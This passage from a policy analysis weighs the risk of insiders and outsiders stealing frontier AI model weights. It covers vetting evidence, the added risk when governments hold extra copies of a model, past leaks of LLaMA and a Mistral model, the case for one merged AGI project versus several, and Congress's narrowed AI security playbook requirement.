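No comparable rate appears to exist for employees of technology companies. The closest is Nowrasteh's count of 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Firms were the victims in 16.3 per cent of cases, which is about 240 cases, or eight a year. But these firms come from across the whole economy, and he does not estimate how many of their employees had access to valuable secrets. Companies may also prefer to dismiss a thief quietly, so the number of cases that reach court may depend more on companies' legal decisions than on how many employees steal.

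The public cases at AI developers are too few for a useful rate. Between 2022 and 2025, one engineer, Linwei Ding, took secrets and was later convicted by a jury, and xAI accused another, Xuechen Li, of taking secrets. If the leading developers had 20,000 employees with access to valuable AI secrets in those years, which is only a guess, the rate would be between 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 40,000 a year. That is at least 25 times the rate for known spies among cleared people. The difference doesn't show that developers' employees are less loyal, because taking a trade secret to another job is a different act from betraying one's country and probably a more tempting one.

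Nowrasteh also found that the yearly chance of being identified as a spy was about 1 in 2.2 million for foreign-born people in the United States and 1 in 13.1 million for native-born Americans. This gives defenders of classified networks only weak evidence that q is higher at developers, which employ many foreign-born researchers, whereas clearances normally go to citizens. About two thirds of the offences against the government in his data are breaches of arms export law, including sales of weapons to Mexican drug cartels. He also divides by whole populations, most of whom never handle a secret.

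### Whether vetting lowers the rate

Vetting would have to cut q, the rate of theft per person, to a quarter of the developer's rate to make up for four times as many people. No public study shows how much vetting lowers that rate, if at all. According to *Espionage*, the 1985 commission wanted research into how well the parts of a background investigation work. Four decades later, there is no published comparison of vetted and unvetted people who had similar access.

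The rates above don't measure the effect of vetting. Cleared people are identified as spies about six times as often as native-born Americans in general, but the obvious reason is that they have access to secrets, so the difference isn't evidence that vetting makes people disloyal. An experiment could measure the effect by giving some people access without vetting them, but that would be reckless. Applicants whom the government rejects can't serve as a comparison group because they never get access.

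Jaros and colleagues give some reason to doubt that initial vetting prevents much theft. In 74 of their 83 cases, there was no evidence that the person had taken the job in order to steal. Most seem to have decided to steal after they were hired, and a background investigation cannot detect an intention that does not yet exist. The researchers conclude that thorough investigations are only the start of a security programme. But the data are also consistent with vetting keeping infiltrators out, which would explain why the sample has so few.

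The warning signs that investigators look for also have a mixed record. Money was the most common motive, but only 21 of the 83 people had shown behaviour before their arrest that matched the official concerns about finances. Twelve had shown behaviour that matched the concerns about alcohol, and 12 the concerns about drugs. All 83 matched the concerns about mishandling protected information, but for most of them the mishandling was part of the crime. Without the same figures for loyal employees, nobody can tell whether 21 in 83 is unusually high.

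Psychological tests have similar problems. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, reviewed research and interviewed nine specialists for PERSEREC. They found solid evidence that some personality traits and mental health problems are related to insider attacks. But few people with these characteristics ever commit one, and applicants may misrepresent themselves to get a job. The researchers judged it premature to test every Defense Department applicant.

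Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 person in 2,000 will become a thief within ten years, and that a test flags 90 per cent of them but also 5 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 applicants, it would flag 45 future thieves and about 5,000 other people. An employer that rejected everyone flagged would turn away more than 100 honest people for each thief.

That cost may be acceptable for a few dozen custodians. Baweja and colleagues recommend starting with the riskiest jobs and retesting people when coworkers or supervisors report a problem. The Energy Department already requires interviews and psychological tests for people in its Human Reliability Program.

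Continuous vetting fits the evidence better than a single investigation, because it can respond when someone's life changes. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) now does this vetting and makes 85 per cent of national security clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025). But automated checks mainly find things like arrests and debts. Trouble at work, such as a demotion or a refused request for leave, contributed to the decision to steal in 20 of the 83 cases that Jaros and colleagues studied, and the employer usually learns of such trouble first.

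Colleagues are another source of warnings. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that somebody usually suspects the insider. Jaros and colleagues found public evidence of such suspicion in only 32 of the 83 cases, though press and court accounts may have left some out. Somebody reported the concern in 23 of the 32. A company can encourage such reports as easily as an agency can, so they give classified networks no clear advantage.

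The government would struggle to measure the effect of continuous vetting even if it tried, because only about 1.4 cases a year are known. Halving that rate would mean seven cases in a decade instead of 14, and chance or a change in prosecution policy could account for much of the difference. Agencies track how long clearances take, but GAO found that much of the data they reported for 2020 to 2024 underestimated those times.

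Vetting probably lowers q somewhat. It excludes some people with obvious conflicts of loyalty, and the prospect of investigation may deter others from applying. The evidence neither establishes nor rules out a fourfold reduction.

### The unknown that matters most

The most important unknown in comparing the two kinds of network is how q differs between their administrators. An owner can count N by listing everyone who could make a usable copy, and can test s by asking trusted staff to try to remove a dummy file the size of the weights. Nobody can test q in the same way, because people may behave differently when the bribe and the buyer are real.

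Experience will not settle the question soon either. In the first table, the host and the developer would each average one attempt every 50 years, although their rates differ by a factor of four. Pooling data from several sites helps only a little. If 1,000 people had held such access for five years without a theft, statisticians could say with 95 per cent confidence only that qs was below about 1 in 1,700 a year, and only if they were sure that any theft would have been discovered. That limit is well above both sites' rates in the table.

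Expert judgement is also thin. Only two of the 32 experts whom RAND interviewed were specialists in insider threats.

Owners can still act without knowing q. If the classified host cut the number of people who could reach the weights from 400 to 40, its risk of insider theft would fall tenfold as long as q stayed the same. Searching 40 people at the door would also be much easier than searching 400.

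## Whether government custody replaces a copy or adds one

If a developer keeps running a model after the government receives a copy, a thief can steal either copy. The second copy could therefore make the model easier to steal, even if the classified network holding it is four times as safe as the developer's cluster.

The effect of government custody depends on what happens to the developer's copy. The government may take an additional copy while the developer keeps its own. It may insist on an exclusive transfer, in which the developer hands over the weights after training and deletes its own copy. Or the training may take place inside a government facility, so the finished weights are never stored on a company's cluster.

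### Today's deployments are added copies

Every publicly known deployment adds a copy. OpenAI kept offering o3 to paying customers after the weights reached Los Alamos, and the model developers in the May 2026 agreements still sell their models commercially. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The four developers' contracts from the summer of 2025 were for prototypes, which became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. All four contracts provide for a two-way exchange of information, which suits companies that continue to develop their own models. Many pages are heavily redacted, and the government has so far released only one contract about a classified deployment, OpenAI's.

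The Pentagon takes these copies to use them. No official appears to have justified the deployments as a way to protect weights from theft. According to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that his main aim was to have several. That policy adds a copy of each supplier's model.

An exclusive transfer would end commercial service of the model, including to some government users, because an air-gapped host cannot answer prompts from the internet. One US official told Vincent they paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The developer could still sell a smaller or older model, but it would give up the product it had spent the most to build. No developer is known to have agreed to such a transfer.

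Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential resources and compel companies to accept certain defence contracts. She thinks a literal reading of the act could put frontier development under government control, but adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice.

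Deletion would also be hard to verify, because a model in commercial use is stored in many data centres, often on other companies' machines, and there are also backups and earlier versions saved during training. Even after deletion, the developer would keep its code, data and methods. RAND estimates that better algorithms add the equivalent of about three times as much computing power each year, so the developer could probably train a similar model before long. A thief who had stolen those methods and had enough chips could probably do the same.

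### How the risks of two copies combine

Suppose insiders have a 1 per cent chance per year of stealing the weights at each site, which was the result of the insider formula in the earlier example. Suppose also that outsiders have a 0.5 per cent chance per year at the classified host and a 5 per cent chance at the developer. All these inputs are invented.

A site's weights stay secure for the year only if every theft attempt by insiders and outsiders fails. The yearly risk of theft is about 1.5 per cent at the classified host (1 − 0.99 × 0.995) and about 6 per cent at the developer (1 − 0.99 × 0.95). If each site holds a copy, attempts must fail at both, so the combined risk is about 7.4 per cent (1 − 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.95).

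| Where the weights are | Yearly risk if all thefts are independent | Yearly risk if outsiders attack the weakest site |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Classified host only | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Developer and classified host | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Developer and a second site with 10% outsider risk | 16.2% | 11.8% |

Replacing the developer's copy with a government one cuts the risk from 6 to 1.5 per cent, while adding a government copy raises it to 7.4 per cent. Even a perfectly secure government network would only bring that higher figure back to 6 per cent, because the developer's copy would be as exposed as before.

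The figures that treat the two sites as independent probably overstate the risk from outsiders. A foreign intelligence service that wants a particular model will look at both sites and attack the easier one. If every outsider who could break into the classified host could also break into the developer's cluster, the second copy would give outsiders no new opportunity, and their chance of success would stay at 5 per cent. The total would be 6.9 per cent, and the whole increase would come from the second group of insiders. Even that increase could disappear if all insider thieves were recruits and the recruiter could make only a fixed number of approaches. The actual risk is probably between these estimates, since an attacker may have a way into a government supplier but none into the developer.

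The same outsiders would gain a lot from a badly guarded second copy. If it had a 10 per cent outsider risk, the total would rise to 11.8 per cent, nearly double the developer's risk alone. A government site could easily be the weaker one. Secret networks may have less physical protection than Top Secret ones, and soldiers need models in places that are hard to defend. A source quoted by Defense One (2026) argued that a model 85 per cent as capable as GPT-5 was worth more on a poorly connected front-line network than GPT-5 was in a data centre that troops couldn't reach. He was talking about start-ups that adapt open-source models, whose weights are already public, but the same argument would favour sending proprietary weights to the front line.

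The total risk also depends on the number of hosts. If the government put the same model on three classified hosts, each with an independent 1.5 per cent risk of theft, the chance that at least one copy was stolen, including the developer's, would be 10.1 per cent. If the government held four companies' models on four separate hosts, the chance that at least one leaked from its custody would be 5.9 per cent. Keeping all four on a single host would lower the chance of a theft to 1.5 per cent, but one administrator might take all four.

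An added copy could still come with measures that reduce the total. If the contract led the government to help the developer, and that help cut the developer's outsider risk from 5 to about 3.6 per cent, the independent total would return to 6 per cent. Any further improvement would leave the model safer than before the government had a copy. But the reduction would come entirely from the help, which the government could give without taking the weights.

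### Before the transfer

An exclusive transfer does not protect the weights while the developer still holds them. If the developer trained and tested the model for three months before handing it over, the risk over the first year would be about 2.6 per cent, with more than half coming from those three months. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that the theft of unreleased models is the real danger to American interests. If so, the weeks before a transfer may be the most important to protect.

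Training in a government facility would avoid this exposure, but the people who train models would have to work there, bring their software, and be able to start, stop and repair runs at short notice. More people at the facility would therefore have a feasible way to reach the weights. On the invented figures, the host's insider risk could rise from 1 per cent to about 5.5 per cent before its total risk matched that of the developer's cluster. That leaves room for many extra staff, but only because the host has such a large advantage against outsiders in this example.

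No frontier model is publicly known to have been trained from the start inside a classified facility.

### Training on classified data

The Pentagon has a more limited plan, to train existing models further on secret material. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays a March 2026 report by MIT Technology Review, based on an unnamed defence official. Commercial language models on classified networks could already read secret documents to answer questions, but they did not learn from them. Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained on classified data, such as surveillance reports, in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases, with clearances. Tests on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, would come first. The Pentagon does not appear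 to have announced that training on classified data has begun.

The Defense Department's reported plan to train AI models would add at least one copy of the weights. The training would happen in a government-approved facility, but it would start from weights a company had already trained, and the company would keep the original. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the results as separate military versions. There might be several if different agencies wanted versions trained on different data.

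A military version would also be a more valuable target than the original. Researchers have got language models to reproduce passages from their training material, so the military version's weights might directly reveal some of the secret data it was trained on. The Pentagon would presumably have to classify such a model at the level of its data, which would keep it off the developer's internet-connected machines. The Pentagon's specialised ChatGPT for unclassified work avoids this problem because, as Fortune (2026) reports, the service keeps users' data within its own environment and does not train on it.

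A model with published weights would become worth stealing only after this kind of training. Defense One describes start-ups that offer to fine-tune open-source models securely for classified use. In that case, only the added training needs protection, and the public copies create no extra risk to it.

Agencies also need consistent rules on who may train models on each agency's classified data. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) included a section on harmonising agencies' policies for such training.

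### Weights that recipients leaked

Model weights have leaked after a developer shared them with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download files from each other's computers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files had spread too widely to remove them all. Within days a programmer had published software that ran the smaller models on a laptop.

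In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and people noticed that it was unusually good. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, then said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The file was compressed and carried a watermark. There appear to be no public reports since then of a recipient leaking a leading developer's weights.

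Neither case involved anything like a classified host. Meta had shared LLaMA so widely that a leak was almost inevitable, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its old model quite openly. If each recipient had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a model, the chance of a leak would be 9.6 per cent with ten recipients and 63 per cent with a hundred. With only a few government hosts, the risk would be much closer to the lower figure, provided they don't pass the weights on.

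As Mistral's watermark suggests, a developer could cheaply give each host a slightly different version of the file to trace a published leak to one site. This might deter someone who wanted to put the model online, but would do little against a state that kept its stolen copy secret.

### One large project or several smaller ones

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research organisation Forethought calls a rough research note, considers what would happen if the Western effort to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) were merged into a single project. That would be a much bigger change than placing copies on government networks. The note's discussion of security applies most directly to government training, since a single project would probably work closely with the US government.

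Merging projects would leave fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. The merged project would also have more money for security than any of the projects it replaced, and would probably have access to the government's best protection.

Some weaknesses, however, grow with the number of people and buildings in a project, so a merged project much larger than its predecessors combined could be easier to get into. It might also provoke more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies, which would remove much of the advantage of merging them. Forethought thinks that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that attackers would have a stronger motive, and it is unsure which effect is larger. It suspects that merging would do more to stop weaker thieves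 than to stop China, which has the skill and would have even more reason to try.

In a published discussion of the note, one reader doubted that a merged project would be more exposed. The reader argued that, for a given total of staff and money, one project should have less to defend than several, since it would need to secure one set of software libraries instead of the three that three companies now use. The reply was that the total might grow. Three developers with 100 employees each might become a government project with 1,000, because the government would invest heavily to beat China.

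If the same share of staff could copy the weights in both cases, the merged project would have a higher insider risk under the insider formula unless its rate of theft per person were at most 30 per cent of the developers' rate. Nobody knows whether government vetting could achieve a rate that low. The reader's point still holds if the government only combines existing teams.

The reader also thought that earlier attacks might matter less, because thieves would get weaker models. That is reasonable if defences improve before models become dangerous, but the reply expressed little confidence that defences would improve in time. The reader's other doubt was about China, since anything that makes theft harder makes it harder for China too. The reply accepted this but argued that a merger might convince China's leaders that they would lose the race unless they stole the weights.

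Another objection was that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. A defender of the note replied that each project needs only to be secure enough for the risk, and expected the government to be able to provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects. The objection is stronger for copies of one model than for rival projects. A thief who breaks into the least secure company gets that company's model, which may not be the best available, but a thief who breaks into the least secure site holding a copy gets the same model that the other sites hold.

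Forethought thinks merging would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate too much power, though it is very unsure. That judgement does not depend on security. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a merger is a good idea, but warns that an insecure government project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

### The study that Congress left out

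The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a bill introduced in the House on 11 June that year, would have required the NSA to examine many of these questions in an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft. The playbook would have described a hypothetical project to build such systems in a "highly secure governmental environment", including the protection of weights, access controls, counterintelligence and insider threats, including clearances. It would also have identified any levels of security that developers could reach only with substantial government involvement. The bill called for a first report to Congress within 90 days and a final one, with a public version, within 270.

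congress.wiki (2025), a site that tracks legislation, showed no progress on the bill after it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young sponsored a Senate version, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*. The House Intelligence Committee also added a playbook section to its annual intelligence bill. While that section was under discussion, ClearanceJobs described a hypothetical government project that would guard weights like weapon designs, with cleared data scientists controlling access.

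Congress passed a much narrower version in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires guidance from the NSA, but it leaves out the government environment, sets no deadline and requires no report to Congress. If the original timetable had started on the day the act became law, the final report would have been due on 14 September 2026.

There is a slim chance that another document keeps the request in force. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* does not mention the playbook, but it tells agencies to follow all direction in both committees' reports, and the House report reprints the committee's bill. However, a section that Congress dropped from the final law would not normally count as such direction. The committees also wrote a classified annex, which could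 include the request.

No public study has followed. In March 2026 the NSA published guidance on weaknesses in the AI supply chain, including data, models and hardware (CADE Project, *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*). It does not appear to have published guidance specifically on keeping weights from foreign states, although the law allows it to issue such guidance in classified form. The NSA centre that would have written the playbook now appears on the agency's website as the *Super Intelligence Security Center*.
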